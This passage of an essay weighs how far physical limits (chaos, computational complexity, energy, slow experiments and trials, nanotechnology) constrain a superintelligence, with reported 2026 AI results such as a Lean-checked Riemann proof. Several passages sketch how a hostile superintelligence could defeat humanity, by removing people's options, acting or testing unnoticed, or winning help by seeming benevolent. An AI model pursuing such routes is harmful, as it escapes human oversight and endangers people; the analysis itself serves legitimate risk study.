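The Nepal guess requires little information, uncanny as it seems. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and a circle with a radius of 8 kilometres covers about 200. That makes roughly 740,000 areas of that size, and picking out one takes between 19 and 20 bits of information, about as much as the answers in a game of twenty questions can provide. A digital photograph contains millions of bits. The picture of rocks did contain clues to its location, though some people thought it didn't, and o3 used only a tiny fraction of the information the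 picture could have held.

Other people got less impressive results. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* includes one reader's test of ten photographs. The model named a Costa Rican resort exactly and came within a kilometre in Jerusalem, but it placed central Illinois in Japan and Buffalo, New York, in South Wales. The reader noticed that it did best at places where tourists take a lot of pictures. Another reader thought the Nepal guess was easy, since someone who plants a flag among high rocks is quite likely to be near Everest. Alexander wasn't convinced, because the model's reasoning mentioned the right trail, but he accepted the general rule about tourist spots. A guesser needs less information from the picture if the place is popular.

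Strong human players can do much of this too. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Willison (2025) reports that o3 narrowly beat the expert Sam Patterson over five rounds, although Patterson guessed better in three of them. Watching o3 play had made Alexander feel like a chimpanzee that thinks it is safe up a tree and then sees a helicopter. He ended up slightly calmer because the model seemed to use clues people can understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky.

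The test supports Yudkowsky's point that people underestimate how much information is in front of them. But o3 had already learned what thousands of places look like, and its makers may have trained it on this task. The photographs also differed in ways that a camera can record. If an apple falling under Newton's laws looks the same on video as one falling under Einstein's, no amount of skill will tell them apart. Some medical data is probably like the photographs, and some is probably like the apple videos.

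### Why small errors ruin long forecasts

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, that no mind can know the present perfectly. In a chaotic system, even a tiny error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until the forecast is useless.

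If errors double in a fixed time T, the forecast stays useful for

t = T × log₂(A / e)

where e is the error at the start and A is the largest error you can tolerate. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely then adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Measuring a million times more precisely adds 40 days. To add a whole year, you would have to measure about 10⁵⁵ times more precisely, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

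Some things become unpredictable much sooner. Suppose each bounce of a pinball multiplies an error in its position by five. An error as wide as an atom then grows to a centimetre in about twelve bounces. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone could track the ball. That limit is millions of times smaller than an atom, but the forecast would still fail after about twenty bounces. A superintelligence with perfect instruments could predict about eight more bounces than one that could measure to the width of an atom.

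Heninger and Johnson note that averages can be predictable even when individual events aren't. A casino can't predict the next roulette spin, but it knows roughly how much it will earn this year. A superintelligence might find useful patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some systems, though, the averages also shift unpredictably.

Chaos is another reason to reject version 1. It doesn't refute version 2, which includes nothing that physics forbids. It counts against version 3 when a plan depends on a long series of events all going as the machine predicted, as the plans of fictional masterminds usually do. It gives people little protection against version 4 (enough to defeat humanity), because our own forecasts fail for the same reasons, and an opponent only has to see somewhat further ahead than we do.

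The same essay suggests that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, since a machine can't control someone precisely for long if it can't predict how they will react. The essay says that single neurons can behave chaotically, but that nobody knows how much this matters for the whole brain. This would be a weak defence, because advertisers and con artists manipulate people without predicting anyone's reactions precisely.

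In a 2017 paper on how far AI could surpass human experts, Kaj Sotala concluded that prediction has real limits but that AI could still do substantially better than people. Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments support him. On questions about world events, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary ones were 100 days ahead. The best forecasters had normal brains and access to the same news, so the ordinary ones were far from the limit of what people could predict. But Tetlock had also found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead.

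### How far ahead can AI see the weather?

Weather is an unusually good test because forecasters can compare their predictions with what happens every day. Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report based on an early computer model whose errors doubled every five days.

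The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Each improvement in the measurements would then extend the forecast by less than the last. If the first thousandfold improvement added eight days, the next four, the next two, and so on, the total gain would never exceed sixteen days. Scientists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from simpler chaos, in which errors of every size double at the same rate.

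AI has already disproved one pessimistic claim about forecasting. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well just by learning from past weather, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of measures and need far less computing power. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, but neural networks don't need such a match. People who argue that a machine could never learn something may likewise be assuming a method it wouldn't use.

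The new models haven't removed the limit, however. A model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained was skilful for about nine days. They also compared versions of another model, Pangu-Weather, that advance the weather in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, and tiny errors in it didn't grow as rapidly as the butterfly effect predicts. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, and the forecast was skilful for only two days.

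Their explanation is that coarse data leave out small, fast movements of air. A model trained on such data can learn the average effect of these movements on large weather systems without picking up the errors they cause. A rough approximation can therefore forecast better than a more faithful copy, but it may miss important things, such as unprecedented extremes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models also failed to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

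Vonich and Hakim found evidence that the two-week limit might be too pessimistic. They ran forecasts for dates in 2020 with GraphCast, an AI weather model, and compared them with what had happened. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the weather. They cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days.

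Nobody could have made those forecasts in 2020, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The improvement was also partly specific to GraphCast. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. They concluded that suitable starting conditions exist, but left open whether anyone could find them in time. If a superintelligence could, it might forecast the weather a month ahead, which would be very valuable to farmers and generals, but it still couldn't tell them whether it would rain on a particular day next year.

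### Steering what you can't predict

A cyclist can't predict the next gust of wind but can still ride in a fairly straight line. If errors double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in 20 days when nobody intervenes. If someone measures and corrects them every day, they grow by only about 41 percent between corrections, and that person can keep this up indefinitely without a 20-day forecast.

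Keeping a system under control can take little information. Control engineers have proved that when errors in a simple system double every two days, a controller needs only slightly more than half a bit of new information a day to keep them bounded.

Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to steer a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers redirected a satellite that had been studying the solar wind and had limited fuel. They sent it past the Moon five times, using small corrections and the Moon's gravity to change its path, and in 1985 it flew through the tail of a comet. They still had to predict its orbit well enough to know where to push.

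An agent can also replace a complicated system with a simpler one. A farmer who can't predict frost can build a greenhouse, and an army that can't predict how a city's defenders will fight can cut off their water. This makes chaos less reassuring to people who fear a hostile superintelligence. If it could take away most of the options that billions of people have, it wouldn't have to foresee what they would do.

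These methods require more than thought. The cyclist has to keep hold of the handlebars. Nobody can push hard enough to turn a hurricane directly, and turning one with a small push weeks ahead would require a forecast that chaos makes impossible. An AI that has to keep correcting its plan also has to keep acting, and each action gives people another chance to notice it. So a machine confined to thinking can't steer anything, but one that can constantly observe and act on the world may achieve much of what versions 3 and 4 claim, despite chaos.

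### Problems with too many possible answers

Some problems are extremely hard even though they involve no uncertainty. Suppose a van has to visit 60 towns and return home by the shortest route. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could check them one at a time. Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve such problems grows with their size. If each extra town doubles the work a method requires, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more towns in the same time.

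But nobody has to check every route. In 1976 Nicos Christofides described a fast method that always finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, and practical programs usually come within a few percent, which is good enough for a delivery company. By 2006 mathematicians had found the exact shortest route for one problem with 85,900 stops by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Even when the worst cases of a problem are very hard, a particular case may not be.

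Proteins are another example. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, yet many proteins reach the right shape in less than a second. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict most of these shapes well because it learned patterns from the many shapes biologists had already measured. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis argues that this works because most things in nature have a stable structure that has survived over time, so there should be a pattern that a neural network can learn.

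This is a good argument about proteins, because evolution has tended to remove the ones that don't fold reliably. It is less convincing about things that haven't been selected in this way, such as the interactions between a new drug and everything else in a patient's body. Even if those interactions follow a pattern, a machine needs data to learn it, and AlphaFold had decades of laboratory measurements.

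For some problems, unlike planning a delivery route, a good approximation is worthless. A common kind of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A nearly correct key won't decrypt anything, and with good encryption a failed guess gives no hint about how close it was. A superintelligence would instead look for a flaw in the encryption or for a person who knows the key.

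So complexity rules out version 1, since we can easily imagine a machine that solves every such problem instantly. It also rules out version 3 for any task that needs an exact answer and has no shortcut. It barely weakens version 4, because a machine trying to defeat people can choose a plan that avoids the problems it can't solve.

### What physics allows a computer to do

Thinking also uses energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

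E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is tiny, but it still makes a large enough search impossible. A machine that tried every possible 256-bit key, erasing just one bit per attempt, would need more than two trillion times the energy that the Sun will give out in its whole life.

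A machine could use less energy by running at a lower temperature or by using circuits that erase almost no information. A quantum computer could do the search in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, still a huge number. None of this would give the machine the infinite computing power reached in the calculation that opens Yudkowsky's 1996 essay.

Physical limits on computing therefore rule out version 1 again, but they are too remote to be much of an argument against the other three. Yudkowsky made this point in *That Alien Message*, where he complained that people who hear that something has a limit assume the limit is a reasonable size. The power of an exploding star has a limit too, he wrote, but a fireproof suit won't protect you from it.

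A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and take around 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a signal could cross a computer a little wider than the distance from London to Newcastle as quickly as one crosses a brain.

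## How much does the physical world slow a superintelligence down?

A human cell in a laboratory dish takes about a day to divide, and a faster computer won't speed that up. If researchers have to watch twenty generations of cells to learn whether a treatment is safe, they will need nearly three weeks, even if a superintelligence thought of the treatment in a second. Delays like this are an objection to version 3 of the capability premise, which says that a superintelligence could do such things quickly and with few resources, but they don't make those things impossible.

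### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), Kevin Kelly gave that name to the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was replying to the Singularity Institute, which had imagined an AI inventing nanotechnology within days. The institute had also written that humans could probably solve the same difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them, and Kelly thought this was the mistake. He argued that centuries of thought wouldn't tell anyone how cells age, because the answer depends on experiments nobody has done, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. He expected people to simulate cells on computers one day, but somebody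 would have to check the simulations against real cells, and those checks could go no faster than the cells themselves.

Kelly agreed that AI would speed up science, but he predicted no instant discoveries, even in the first year after a superhuman AI appeared. This looks too cautious for mathematics, given how quickly OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But Kelly's examples all come from experimental sciences, and mathematicians don't have to run experiments.

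### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei tried to estimate how much faster science would go with AI, which Kelly didn't do. He imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It could direct laboratory robots and tell human scientists which experiments to run.

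Amodei suggested asking what runs short once there is plenty of intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. His first answer was the speed of the outside world. Growing bacteria can take days, an animal experiment months, and a study of people decades. Each experiment often depends on the result of the last, so researchers can't do them all at once.

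Amodei's second answer was data, which particle physicists lack. Biologists have plenty, but much of it is noisy or incomplete. Amodei once worked on ways to measure the proteins in a sample, and the results often didn't show which kinds of cell the proteins came from.

The third limit, intrinsic complexity, covers chaos and also human metabolism, where it is hard to change one reaction without disturbing many others.

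The fourth limit is people. Amodei thought regulation and misplaced fears had held back nuclear power and supersonic aircraft, although both work. He was describing a friendly AI, which wouldn't break laws or harm anyone to get around such obstacles. A hostile one might, so this limit does more to delay the benefits people hope for than the harms they fear.

The last limit is physical law, which restricts how many transistors fit on a chip, for example. Amodei expected the other limits to loosen over time. A clever scientist might find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that once required live animals, or design the collider that supplies the missing data.

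Amodei guessed that AI would bring biology 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

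This is fairly good evidence that ideas are sometimes the bottleneck. But a list of discoveries that people could have made earlier leaves out the ones they couldn't, and researchers who succeed repeatedly may have better laboratories as well as better ideas.

Amodei was open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average speed is similar, but some experiments have to happen one after another, and a delay of several months matters much more to a project that has only a year.

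Amodei has since made similar remarks about the limits of intelligence. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted by commenters on the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some problems than 100 million geniuses. He said that more intelligence keeps helping in chess, but in biology "you just have to try things".

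In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei paid more attention to regulators. A drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process, and he warned that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overload it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some tests on animals and patients.

### Seven years of waiting

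In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. Amdahl's law, as people now write it, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years of thinking and seven of trials and waiting. If AI speeds up only the thinking, then p, the share of the original time that AI speeds up, is 0.3.

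| Speed of thought | Thinking | Trials and waiting | Total | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 × |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 years | 7 years | 8.5 years | 1.18 × |
| Ten times as fast | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 × |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.43 × |

Even infinitely fast thought would make the whole job only about 1.4 times faster. Once thought is ten times as fast as it is now, speeding it up further would save less than four months.

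Moderna's Covid vaccine is a more extreme case. The company settled on a design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine about eleven months later. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. (Those two days were enough only because scientists had spent years working on similar vaccines.)

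Speeding up one step also makes another the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Repairing the flaws is now the slow part of defending computers. The company also expects that if people can't review code as quickly as its AI writes it, their reviews will determine how fast AI development proceeds.

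Amdahl's law shows how much Amodei's forecast requires. A single project can go ten times faster only if the steps that AI can't speed up take no more than a tenth of its current time. If trials take seven of a project's ten years, AI has to help shorten them or make better use of them.

### Fewer failed trials

Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds. If AI could choose better candidates, patients would benefit even if trials took just as long.

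Suppose researchers make one attempt at a time to cure a disease, and each attempt takes ten years and has a 10 percent chance of working. On average, they need ten attempts, or 100 years. If instant thought cuts each attempt to seven years and better designs raise the chance of success to 50 percent, they need an average of two attempts, or 14 years. The whole search is about seven times faster, even though each attempt is only about 1.4 times faster.

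The example exaggerates how slow research is today, because companies test many drugs at once and abandon most failures early. But the benefit is still large if they run the trials side by side, because 50 of every 100 drugs in trials would work instead of 10.

Amodei speculated in an interview that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials, responds in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed.

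Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7 percent of the final, largest trials succeed, compared with about 57.8 percent for all diseases. Yet only two such drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, until enough of them have broken a bone. This costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

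Amodei's partial answer is that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Moderna had a clear result after only 95 people in its trial had caught Covid, because 90 of them had received a placebo. But even if a drug prevented every fracture, researchers would still have to wait for people who aren't taking it to break their bones.

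A company can sometimes shorten the wait by enrolling more people, since 20,000 people will have about as many fractures in one year as 10,000 will in two. This doesn't work for ageing, because watching a million people for a month won't show whether a drug lets them live to 150. Amodei conceded in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not yet know that they had done it.

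Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo expects AI to help find more of these early signs, but says the effort to get regulators to accept bone density took 12 years. The science was ready, but different companies held the trial data and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work. She also argues that AI won't get very good at predicting which drugs will work until it has far more data from early human trials. These trials can start about twice as fast in Australia as in the United States, because an ethics committee approves most of them and researchers only have to notify the regulator.

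So biology takes up some of the seven years and paperwork takes up some. Intelligence alone couldn't abolish the paperwork, but governments could, and they would have a stronger reason to if most new drugs worked.

### Los Alamos and the price of a denser chip

Gautam Mukunda argues in The Korea Times that the United States has already tried putting a country of geniuses in one place. During the Second World War, it gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb.

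The figure is correct. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists about $74 million for Los Alamos out of $1.89 billion, or 3.9 percent. The historian Alex Wellerstein used the same table in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) and found that some 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. He thinks German scientists weren't very far from understanding how to make a bomb, but that Germany never came close to having one because it never reached industrial production.

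But 4 percent understates how much the project spent on science. The table lists about another 4 percent separately for research and development, and another 1 percent or so went to a laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Work that makes up a small share of the cost can still be essential. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

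Better knowledge would have saved the Manhattan Project some money. It built plants to make heavy water in case graphite didn't work in its reactors, then hardly used the heavy water during the war. But these plants accounted for only about 1 percent of the project's total cost, and physicists who knew everything in advance would still have needed factories.

The US government wanted the atomic bomb badly enough to pay for the factories Los Alamos needed, and a government or a large company might do the same for a superintelligence that needed factories.

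Mukunda also cites evidence that research gets harder as it goes on. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. But by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8 percent a year. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease.

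These numbers are less discouraging for AI than they look. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so an 18-fold increase in researchers means each doubling took roughly 15 percent more of them than the one before. A thousandfold increase, which might be easy if the researchers are copies of an AI, would make up for about 50 such increases.

But taken literally, the equation also implies that a thousand times as many researchers could double chip density in under 18 hours, even though making a single batch of advanced chips takes about three months.

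The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models make this mistake. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. Its speed would depend partly on how quickly we get better at dividing research into tasks that many workers can do at once. If this ability grows as fast as the number of automated researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags a lot, growth may speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this ability. Copies of one mind also share its blind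 spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky has often used nanotechnology to explain how a hostile superintelligence could avoid waiting years for factories. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines, gets ordinary laboratories to make the proteins, and then uses the first machines to build better ones. In the version that Kelly quoted in 2008, this takes a few days. Yudkowsky later wrote about "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material, which would let an AI do without our factories.

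The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible. He wrote that the machines' fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of what they were holding.

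Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right positions and let them bond. He pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already build molecules to a plan. In 2003 Smalley answered that biological machinery needs water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes.

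Smalley's first objection was weak because it addressed a machine that Drexler hadn't designed. But Drexler had calculations and no working machine. In 2006, a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform. Living cells show that molecular machines made of soft, wet materials can copy themselves, but they don't show whether machines made of diamond could do the same.

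In 2023 titotal reviewed experiments in which scientists used the fine tips of microscopes to move single atoms on surfaces such as silicon. Nobody had built even a tiny block of diamond this way, and a British project that hoped to work with diamond had more success with silicon. titotal concluded that the field was a very long way from making diamondoid bacteria, and that an AI would need a great deal of laboratory work to make them.

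Protein design has gone much better. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. South Korea approved a Covid vaccine based on a designed protein in 2022. Baker's lab has also designed proteins that fit together like an axle and a wheel, though they had no motor to turn the wheel. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that 16 percent of the antibodies its AI had designed bound to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 percent for earlier computational methods.

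This is impressive progress, but with a success rate of 16 percent the designs still have to be tested, and a machine part has to do more than stick to something. If a machine needs five new parts and each has a 16 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work the first time is about 1 in 10,000. If a better designer raises the chance for each part to 90 percent, all five work 59 percent of the time, so intelligence can replace a lot of testing. But a bacterial ribosome has more than 50 proteins, and the chance that 50 parts all work at 90 percent each is only about half a percent.

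Sudden power through nanotechnology therefore looks unlikely unless an AI can design almost perfectly without tests or run many tests unnoticed. Version 4 of the capability premise, that a superintelligence could do enough to defeat humanity, doesn't depend on this route. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post that defends the fear of AI against Kelly, admits that the slowness of the physical world could be the main limit on a young superintelligence. But it argues that the superintelligence wouldn't have to rise fast, because people would help an AI that seemed benevolent and promising.

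### Can a better mind avoid the wait?

The LessWrong post about Amodei's beliefs criticizes him for expecting too little, the opposite of Kelly's complaint. Its author thinks that a vastly smarter mind could get around what look like fundamental bottlenecks and produce "magical-seeming outcomes extremely quickly". One commenter objected to the title, arguing that Amodei's country of geniuses already fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The author replied that a real superintelligence would achieve far more than Amodei lists, and gave strong nanotechnology as an example.

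Another commenter noted that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, and asked why anyone who knows them would, in principle, need experiments. Others answered that the laws don't include how things are arranged at the start, so you can't deduce anything useful about a dog without first finding out what a dog is.

Even with a perfect description of a cell, calculating its behaviour from the laws of physics would be hopeless. A human cell contains about 100 trillion atoms. A typical simulation advances in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a day in the cell's life takes nearly 10²⁰ steps. If each atom needs 1,000 operations per step, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second will need about 270 billion years.

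Kelly was right that someone has to check a simulation against reality. Useful simulations take shortcuts, and researchers learn which ones are safe by comparing the results with experiments. But they don't have to repeat the experiments for every new question. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and relies partly on simulations to check that its weapons would still work. It can trust the simulations because it carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped.

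Running experiments at the same time helps most when none of them depends on another. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand compounds in the time one laboratory takes to test one. It is harder to save time this way when each result determines what to do next. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking a month and having two possible results that lead to different next experiments. You could finish in one month instead of ten by running every experiment you might need at once, but that would mean running 1,023 experiments. With 30 rounds, it would mean more than a billion. This approach is impossible if an experiment uses something that the previous one produced.

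A cleverer scientist could predict most results and run only the experiments most likely to work. This is a good reason to think a superintelligence might make progress faster than Amodei estimates. It might need far fewer rounds of experiments than human scientists do, though each wrong guess would add another month.

In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, another online discussion, a commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei doesn't claim that, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them. But he does give a rate of progress, and nobody has studied a mind much cleverer than ours to check it.

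We also don't know how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data. Kelly wrote that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature. That may be true of the whole body, but reading can reveal more than he suggested. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, noticed two groups of papers that hardly ever cited each other. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers cold and numb, often have unusually thick blood, and the other reported that fish oil thins blood. Swanson suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

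There may be thousands of connections like this in the tens of millions of medical papers, which are more than any person has time to read. A superintelligence might find them all in an afternoon, but many would be wrong, so they would have to be tested. Testing ten thousand connections on a hundred patients each would take a million volunteers.

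## Which of the promised feats has AI achieved?

In *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky listed seven promises: a visit to Mars, a grand unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity. He agreed that the list should sound wrong, but only because it understates what intelligence can do.

The essay gives no dates, so an item not yet achieved doesn't prove him wrong. But his list is a fairer test than a list of AI's successes would be, because he chose the items nineteen years ago without knowing which would be easiest for machines.

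| Promise | Where it stands in December 2026 | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A visit to Mars | Nobody has gone | Planned short drives for a rover |
| A grand unified theory | No theory has experimental support | Nothing decisive |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Much of the proof |
| A cure for obesity | Good drugs, but no cure | Very little |
| A cure for cancer | No general cure | Helps doctors find tumours |
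| A cure for ageing | None | Early laboratory work |
| A cure for stupidity | None | Answers, which can get in the way of learning |

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 turn up irregularly, but a formula can estimate how many there are up to any number x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a method that Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out gives about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in such estimates to a function that begins

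ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

He extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. His hypothesis is that every point where the extended function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If that is true, then for any x above 2,657 the estimate is off by less than

√x × ln x / 8π

For a million this comes to about 550, and the actual error is 129. Mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but a proof has to cover all of them.

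On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general form of it. They had started about six weeks earlier, on 6 October, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge explains where the idea came from in an announcement that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians solved a simpler version of the problem long ago, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One solution, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of points of a certain kind by building a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 such points. But a zero can count more than once, as the zero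 of (x − 3)² at 3 counts twice. If the polynomial's zero at each point counts ten times, there can be at most ten points.

Differentiating the polynomial can detect these repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge had found something that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. This led to long chains of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge thought that choice would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that from then on, Claude "far outpaced me".

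He released the proof as 17 million lines of code rather than as a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. Their statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib words it. Several independently written programs checked the logic, including two that have been proven never to accept a false proof.

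One team has since compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, Datta reports. But nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the argument yet. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao praising the progress but saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it.

Mathematicians can't follow this proof yet, but they could use a computer to confirm within a day that it was right. Yudkowsky's medieval homeowner, who couldn't follow the drawing of an air conditioner, would have had to build the machine to find out whether it worked.

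The proof showed that this kind of mathematics was not decades beyond AI. Very few people had expected it so soon. In October Tao had suggested that people and AI might find a proof together by 2050. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

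The article also describes a thought experiment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The real proof needed far less hardware. In December 2024, Yudkowsky had told people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, since the news would come sooner or later.

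### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

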